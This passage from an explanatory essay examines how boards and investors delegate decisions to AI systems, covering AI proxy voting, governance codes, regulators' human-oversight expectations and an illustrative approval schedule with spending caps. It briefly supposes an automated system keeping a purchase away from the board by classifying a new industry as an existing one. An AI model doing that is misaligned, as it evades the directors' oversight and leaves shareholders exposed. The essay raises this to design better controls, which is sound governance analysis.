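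Estin and colleagues work for Kekst CNC, a communications firm that carried out the study with data tools from Five Blocks, a reputation-management firm. Kekst advises companies on defending themselves against activists, so it benefits if companies worry about how chatbots will vote.

### Software on both sides of the vote

Suppose the hypothetical company's automated system recommends buying the $1.5 billion target with 24 million new shares and $300 million in cash. The directors approve the purchase without questioning the valuation. New York's rules require a shareholder vote, and investors vote 80 million of the 100 million shares.

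AI tools cast 56 million votes in favour of the purchase, 40 million of them on behalf of index funds, and nobody reviews the votes. People who have studied the target cast the other 24 million votes against. The purchase passes with 70%, the target turns out to be worth only $1.2 billion, and each original share loses $2.42 in value.

Nobody on the winning side, either on the board or among the shareholders, judged the merits, and the people who did all voted no. The shareholder vote may not have been an independent check on the board's decision, because the investors' tools probably drew on the document that the company sent to shareholders, which presented the first system's valuation. An error in that valuation could therefore have passed both checks.

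The directors' failure is the clearest, because they had a duty to use their own judgement on this purchase. But the shareholder vote may help them in court. In *Corwin v. KKR* (2015), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the business judgment rule normally protects a transaction once a fully informed, uncoerced majority of disinterested shareholders has approved it. The case concerned shareholders of the acquired company, but a buyer's directors would surely try to use it too.

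*Corwin* assumes that shareholders can weigh a transaction for themselves. If software decides their votes, the directors would be relying on an approval that may itself have been based on the board's recommendation. A shareholder who sued could argue that the vote was not fully informed if the company never disclosed that the directors had simply adopted an automated system's valuation.

Whether the fund managers failed in their duty depends on what they did beforehand. A manager that set a careful policy and tested its tool on past mergers could argue that it took reasonable care, even though nobody there studied this one. A manager that installed the tool and never checked it would struggle to show that it had voted "on an informed basis", as Daly puts it. If the client had agreed that the manager would not vote, the manager would have no duty to assess the purchase. An ordinary investor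 who votes her own shares owes the other shareholders no duty, so she may follow a chatbot.

The law therefore does not guarantee that anyone on the shareholders' side will judge a merger. Only the directors clearly have a duty to assess the particular transaction, so a shareholder vote is a poor reason to let them leave that assessment to software.

The index funds' choice of voting method can still decide the result:

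| What the index funds do with their 40 million shares | Votes for | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let their AI tools vote in favour | 56 million | 24 million | Passes with 70% |
| Mirror the other shareholders | 32 million | 48 million | Fails with 40% |
| Leave the shares unvoted | 16 million | 24 million | Fails with 40%, if there is a quorum |

With mirror voting, the index funds cast their votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders, so the people who studied the target decide the outcome. Leaving the shares unvoted would have a similar effect, but only 40% of all shares would take part, and many companies need a majority of shares to be represented for a meeting to be valid. Mirroring would be no improvement if most of the other shareholders also followed AI tools.

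### Votes that nobody studied before

Defenders of automated voting can reply that most shareholders never studied these decisions anyway. An investor with 200 votes will not change the result, so he has little reason to spend a weekend reading the merger documents. Index fund managers also have little reason to research the decision, because they pay for the work while rival funds that own the same shares get much of the benefit.

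For these investors, an AI tool that reads the whole document adds scrutiny. One investor told EY that "there is no hiding in the footnotes anymore". The tools are less useful if a problem is not in any public document. They may also all miss the same problem if they run on similar models, although following two proxy advisers carries a similar risk.

The reply is strongest for routine votes and small investors. It is weaker for contested mergers, because analysts at the proxy advisers did study those, even when the managers who followed their advice did not. If managers replace the proxy advisers with AI tools, fewer people may examine each merger. The tools would also lose the recommendations that chatbots often cited in Kekst's study.

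Managers could keep some of that human scrutiny by using AI to choose which votes people should study. A manager could run its tool several times on each vote and send the vote to an analyst if the answers differ. JPMorgan's guidelines already list lack of consensus and the size of the holding among the reasons to send a vote to a committee. Repeating the question would not catch an error the tool makes every time, so a manager with a large stake in a merger would still want someone to read the documents.

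## What codes, regulators and investors ask to be kept for people

A shareholder vote on a merger does not guarantee that any person assesses the deal, so it is important which decisions the board keeps for itself. Statutes specify this for a few matters. Governance codes, financial supervisors and large investors set expectations for many more, and some of them now mention AI, which company statutes rarely do.

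### How a governance code binds

A governance code is a set of recommended practices for boards. Britain's is the *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), issued by a regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC). Commercial companies and closed-ended investment funds listed in London must apply its broad Principles, and must either comply with its more detailed Provisions or explain why they have not ("comply or explain").

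A company may depart from a Provision if it explains why. Investors decide whether the explanation is good enough, and if it is not, they can sell their shares or vote against the directors. Under the Code's introduction (reproduced in White & Case, 2024), investors should consider explanations thoughtfully and take account of the company's circumstances.

Until 2018 the Code recommended a formal schedule of matters reserved for the board's decision. The current version requires only that the board's responsibilities be written down and made public, though many companies still publish a schedule. The FRC also issues guidance on how boards make decisions. The Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland heard that some investors were treating this guidance as part of the Code, and stresses that it is not mandatory.

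No Provision of the UK Corporate Governance Code mentions automated systems, so applying one to them is a matter of interpretation. Provision 29, under which boards declare each year whether their company's material controls worked, is probably the most relevant. A spending limit is surely a material control if it is all that stops a system from committing $1.5 billion.

The G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance (2023), an international standard for governments, divide major decisions between shareholders and the board. Shareholders should approve or take part in fundamental changes, such as amending the charter, authorising new shares or entering a transaction that in effect sells the company. The board's functions include "overseeing" major acquisitions, a weaker term than "approving".

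South Africa's code uses a different approach, "apply and explain". Under the Institute of Directors in South Africa's *King V Code on Corporate Governance for South Africa 2025* (2025), every organisation that adopts the code applies all of its principles and explains any recommended practice that it changed or left out. The board then gives its opinion on whether these efforts together achieved good governance. The code took effect for financial years starting from January 2026, according to the Basel Institute on Governance. The head of the Institute of Directors told JSE Magazine that it was too early to judge the code's impact.

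### Deciding, intervening and being responsible

"Human oversight" can mean that a person decides, that a person can intervene or that a person is responsible. Suppose the hypothetical company's system agrees to buy the $1.5 billion target on a Friday evening and will sign on Sunday unless a director objects. It messages all six directors, but none opens the message, and the system signs. The directors could have intervened and are responsible for the purchase, but none of them decided to make it.

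If the purchase instead lapsed unless the board approved it, somebody would at least have to act. But a good purchase would also lapse if nobody read the message.

King V recommends clear accountability for what AI systems do, along with "human oversight and override mechanisms" in proportion to the risk. A board could follow this recommendation and still let a system buy businesses, provided that someone could stop it. The code separately recommends that the board approve a list of the powers it reserves for itself, but this recommendation does not mention AI and leaves the contents of the list to the board. The code also defines accountability to include answering for responsibilities that the board has delegated.

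Elani Vogel of the South African firm Loxton Forensics reads King V more strictly, saying that the code, the Companies Act and the common law all require humans to make corporate decisions. The directors' duties in the Act support her reading better than the code's paragraph on AI does. The company-law researcher Rehana Cassim, writing in allAfrica's *AI Has Arrived in South Africa's Boardrooms* (2026), finds that current South African law gives little guidance. She would let boards delegate to systems that do administrative work, and perhaps to systems that recommend, if directors supervise them. She would not let boards delegate to autonomous systems, such as one that makes investments within limits set by the board. Her proposal would therefore prohibit the third degree of automation as well as the fourth.

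The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) comes closest to insisting that a person decide. It argues that AI agents will not replace directors because the law requires directors to be natural persons and the community expects humans to make such weighty decisions (AICD). It asserts this expectation but does not measure it. AICD's *AI use by directors and boards* gives an imaginary example in which AI informs a board without making choices for it. Directors considering an acquisition in Asia read the board papers, then question an AI model trained on the company's records. They learn that an earlier board had considered a similar purchase, and they ask management for a further paper.

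The same publication also tells boards to define where human judgement ends and "machine-driven actions begin". Each board is therefore left to decide how far to automate decisions below its own level, including whether to buy small competitors.

Financial supervisors can put more pressure on companies than bodies that issue voluntary codes. Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees in late 2025 and wrote to the whole industry the following April. APRA (2026) expects companies to keep an inventory of their AI uses, assign responsibility for each system throughout its life and have "human involvement for high-risk decisions". The letter does not define a high-risk decision or specify whether a person must approve it or only be able to stop it. APRA also found that boards relied too heavily on suppliers' presentations. It proposed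 no additional requirements but threatened to enforce the existing ones against companies that manage AI risks badly.

The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, published an opinion in August 2025 that also calls for human oversight in proportion to the risk. It concerns insurers' use of AI in work such as pricing and claims, so applying it to an insurer's acquisitions would extend its scope.

Responsibility is the easiest of the three demands to write down, but companies can divide it among too many people. AICD's *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2026) reports a University of Technology Sydney survey on which roles were primarily responsible for safe and lawful AI. The most common answers were the chief executive (53%) and the technology or data chief (46%), while only 22% of respondents named the board. The percentages for the five roles add up to 176%, so many respondents must have named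 more than one. If an automated purchase went wrong, each of those people could reasonably say that another was responsible.

### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed legal duties on human oversight, but they apply only to high-risk systems. These include safety components of products such as machinery, and systems for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring of individuals, education and law enforcement. The list does not include choosing a merger, pricing a share issue or selling a company's assets.

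Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For the high-risk uses listed in the Act, these duties start to apply on 2 December 2027. They mostly ensure that people can intervene and, with few exceptions, do not require a person to make each decision.

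If the hypothetical company uses one system to choose the $1.5 billion target and another to choose which employees to dismiss after the merger, only the dismissal system is on the list, because it affects people's employment. The system that chooses the target is not covered, even though its choice may be the reason for the dismissals. Legislators designed the Act to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, which do not include the value of a shareholding.

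| | Must a person decide? | Must a person be able to intervene? | Must a person be responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| King V | The board chooses which powers to reserve | Yes, in proportion to risk | Yes |
| AICD | Yes, for the board's own decisions | Yes | Yes |
| APRA | Unclear: "human involvement" in high-risk decisions | Unclear, for the same reason | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Generally no | Yes, for high-risk systems | The developer and the user of a high-risk system have duties |

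### What investors want companies to disclose

Investors mainly ask who oversees AI. *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations* (Morrison, 2026) summarises reports from the two main proxy advisers. In a 2024 survey by Glass Lewis, 65% of American investors said companies should clearly disclose the board's role in AI governance and ethics. Nearly half wanted companies to write that role into a committee charter or similar document. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of the world's largest shareholders, has also published expectations on AI, including board accountability and transparency.

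Few companies meet these expectations. ISS reviewed more than 3,000 American companies and found that 245 of them, about 8%, disclosed board oversight of AI. Larger companies do better. Glass Lewis found that 54% of the S&P 100 disclosed board oversight, 45% disclosed an AI policy and 28% disclosed both, which leaves 29% that disclosed neither.

Companies that say nothing about their oversight of AI face mild consequences. Under its 2025 guidelines, Glass Lewis generally did not base voting recommendations on AI oversight unless poor oversight had materially harmed shareholders, so it would generally respond to a bad acquisition only after they had lost money.

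A company can satisfy these demands by reporting that its audit committee oversees AI, without revealing whether software chooses its acquisitions. Shareholders would learn more if the company disclosed the largest transaction a system may complete without a person's approval and the most money all its systems together may commit in a year.

### Which decisions boards say they are reviewing

Boards are also considering the question themselves. In the 2026 Board Intelligence survey, 49% of directors were reviewing which decisions should remain human-led. Pantelides (2026), in *Board decision-making under pressure as AI forces leaders into higher-stakes choices*, describes the sample as 405 people at organisations with revenue above £50 million in Britain, the United States, the Nordic countries and the Middle East. It included chief executives, finance chiefs and non-executive directors. On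 another question, 27% of executives, 12% of non-executives and 18% of all respondents thought that their board strongly enabled innovation, which implies that about 40% of respondents were executives.

Pantelides reports that 84% of boards had discussed the subject, but does not give the 49% figure. Both figures can be right, since discussing something is easier than reviewing it. Neither figure shows which decisions the boards had in mind or whether any board had reached a conclusion.

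Board Intelligence sells AI software to boards, so it benefits if directors believe their rivals are already dealing with the question. But its chief executive, Pippa Begg, told Birchall that giving AI a formal vote would be "a dangerous leap".

Other evidence suggests that boards are at an earlier stage. Deloitte found that nearly half of public companies did not expressly support using AI for board work, and that respondents were often unsure whether their board used it. A board that doesn't know whether its own members use AI probably lacks a complete list of the decisions that software makes elsewhere in the company.

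### An approval schedule for the hypothetical company

A board that wanted to limit what it delegates to automated systems could extend the traditional schedule of reserved matters to cover them. The illustrative schedule below assumes that the company is incorporated in Delaware and listed in New York.

| Decision | What the system may do alone | Who must approve anything more |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of the company's products | Set prices within fixed limits | The finance chief, once revenue falls $5 million short of forecast |
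| Buying businesses in the company's existing industry | Spend up to $50 million in cash on each, and $250 million in any 12 months | The full board |
| Buying businesses in a new industry | Recommend | The full board |
| Issuing shares | Recommend | The full board or, in an emergency, a committee of three directors |
| A merger, or a sale of the company or most of its assets | Recommend | The full board, then shareholders where the law requires |
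| Adopting a new system or raising these limits | Nothing | The full board |

The finance chief would formally hold the authority to buy small businesses, since company law generally gives software none. She could suspend the system at any time. The board would have a person who is responsible and can intervene, but it would have accepted that no person decides on each purchase of a small business.

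The $250 million cap limits how much that choice can cost. Even if every business the system bought were worthless, shareholders would lose $2.50 a share, or 5%, unless the businesses also came with debts. The cap has to cover all the company's systems together, because three systems with separate caps could spend $750 million. It also has to apply to any 12-month period, because under a calendar-year cap a system could spend $250 million in December and another $250 million in January.

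In the earlier example of thirty purchases, each overpriced by $10 million, the cap would require the board to assess the last 25. At $200,000 each in directors' time and advisers' fees, the 25 assessments would cost $5 million, or 5 cents a share. Rejecting one overpriced purchase would save $10 million. If nearly all the purchases were sound, the reviews would probably cost more than they saved, and the board could consider a higher cap.

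The revenue trigger would catch the earlier pricing error on 33 products on the eighth day. The forecast must come from outside the pricing system, because the system may otherwise forecast the low revenue that its prices produce.

AICD recommends that companies using AI agents document which tasks an agent may perform, restrict what it can access and change, and log its actions. For the small purchases, the log should include the version of the model and the data it used. For decisions that go to the board, the record should also contain:

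- the options that the system rejected, including any that would have required a shareholder vote
- each director's own view of the price, written down before seeing the system's figure
- what the directors questioned, and what changed as a result
- the names of those who approved

The Australian Institute of Company Directors advises board members to speak before anyone consults the AI, so that its answer does not anchor theirs. Asking for the directors' views first follows this advice. It takes more of their time, and some will write down a number without much thought, but it still gives shareholders better evidence than polished minutes do.

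Someone also has to decide which row of the schedule a transaction belongs to. If the system does this, it can keep a purchase away from the board by classifying a new industry as one the company already operates in. The company secretary, who already manages what reaches the board, would be a better choice.

The board would review the schedule every year, and sooner if a supplier replaced the model, a system exceeded a limit or the company's market value fell by a fifth. A fixed dollar limit becomes looser as a company shrinks. If the share price halved, $250 million would be 10% of market value instead of 5%. The board could prevent this by setting the cap at $250 million or 5% of market value, whichever is lower.

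A board cannot use a schedule to control a system it does not know about. AICD warns that suppliers often build AI into ordinary software without making it obvious, so the company would need the kind of inventory that APRA expects from banks.

### An emergency share issue

Suppose the market falls sharply and the company's share price drops to $30, although its business is still worth $40 a share. The system forecasts a cash shortage and recommends selling $300 million of new shares at once. If it could act alone, it would sell 10 million shares at $30:

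($4.0 billion + $0.3 billion) ÷ 110 million shares ≈ $39.09

The schedule requires directors to approve the sale. Suppose the price falls to $29 in the four hours it takes to assemble the emergency committee, and to $25 by the time the full board meets the next day. The directors may also find that the company can borrow the money instead. Leaving aside interest and fees, the results are:

| What happens | New shares | Value per original share |
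|---|---|---|
| The system sells at once | 10.0 million | $39.09 |
| The committee approves the sale after four hours | 10.3 million | $38.97 |
| The full board approves the sale the next day | 12.0 million | $38.39 |
| The directors borrow instead | None | $40.00 |

Waiting for the committee costs shareholders 12 cents if it approves the sale but gains them 91 cents if it finds a loan, so the wait is worthwhile if the chance of finding a loan is above about 12%. Waiting for the full board costs 70 cents, so the chance would have to be above about 43%. These figures exaggerate the cost of delay, since the price could just as easily have recovered. The greater danger is that the company runs out of cash while directors try to reach one another.

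The committee is a reasonable compromise, and Delaware law lets a committee of directors approve a share issue that needs no shareholder vote. Its drawback is that three directors make a decision that affects everyone, possibly without the director who knows the company's lenders best.

The board could avoid even the four-hour delay by authorising the finance chief in advance to sell shares above a minimum price. But a minimum of $48, set when the shares were trading at $50, would block the sale just when the company needed the money. A minimum tied to the latest market price would allow the sale however far the shares had fallen. The board could instead allow sales close to the market price down to $35 a share and require the committee's approval below that, though a sale at $30 would then still have to wait for the committee to meet.

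### A bid that expires on Monday

Suppose the market is calm and the shares are trading at $50. On Friday morning a bidder offers $60 a share in cash for the whole company and gives the board until Monday morning to sign a merger agreement. The schedule does not allow a faster route for this decision, and Delaware law would not allow the system to accept the offer anyway.

The system can still save the directors time by producing a valuation and a summary of the agreement within hours. The board then has to decide whether to sign by Monday or ask for more time. Suppose that two more weeks would raise the price to an average of $63 if the bidder stayed, but that the shares would return to $50 if it left. If *p* is the chance that the bidder leaves, asking for more time is better when:

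63(1 − *p*) + 50*p* > 60

This is true if *p* is below about 23%. If the directors ask for more time and the bidder leaves, shareholders lose the $10 premium, $1 billion in total. A model can estimate *p*, but it will have few similar bids to learn from, and a director who has negotiated with this bidder before may know more.

Signing on Monday without a proper assessment carries its own risk. The bidder in *Van Gorkom* also gave the directors about three days. The court held them grossly negligent, partly because no crisis or emergency justified their haste, so a bidder's deadline does not necessarily count as an emergency for the company.

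The directors could reduce the pressure by signing on Monday while keeping the right to accept a better offer before the shareholder vote. They would normally have to agree to pay the first bidder a fee if they used that right. If the fee were 3% of the price, or $1.80 a share, a rival willing to pay $63 a share in total could offer shareholders only $61.20, and some rivals would not bid.

Even with that right, the directors need to know by Monday whether $60 is a fair price. If they studied a valuation every year from people who did not use the company's system, they could compare the offer with it. The valuation might cost $1 million a year, or one cent a share.
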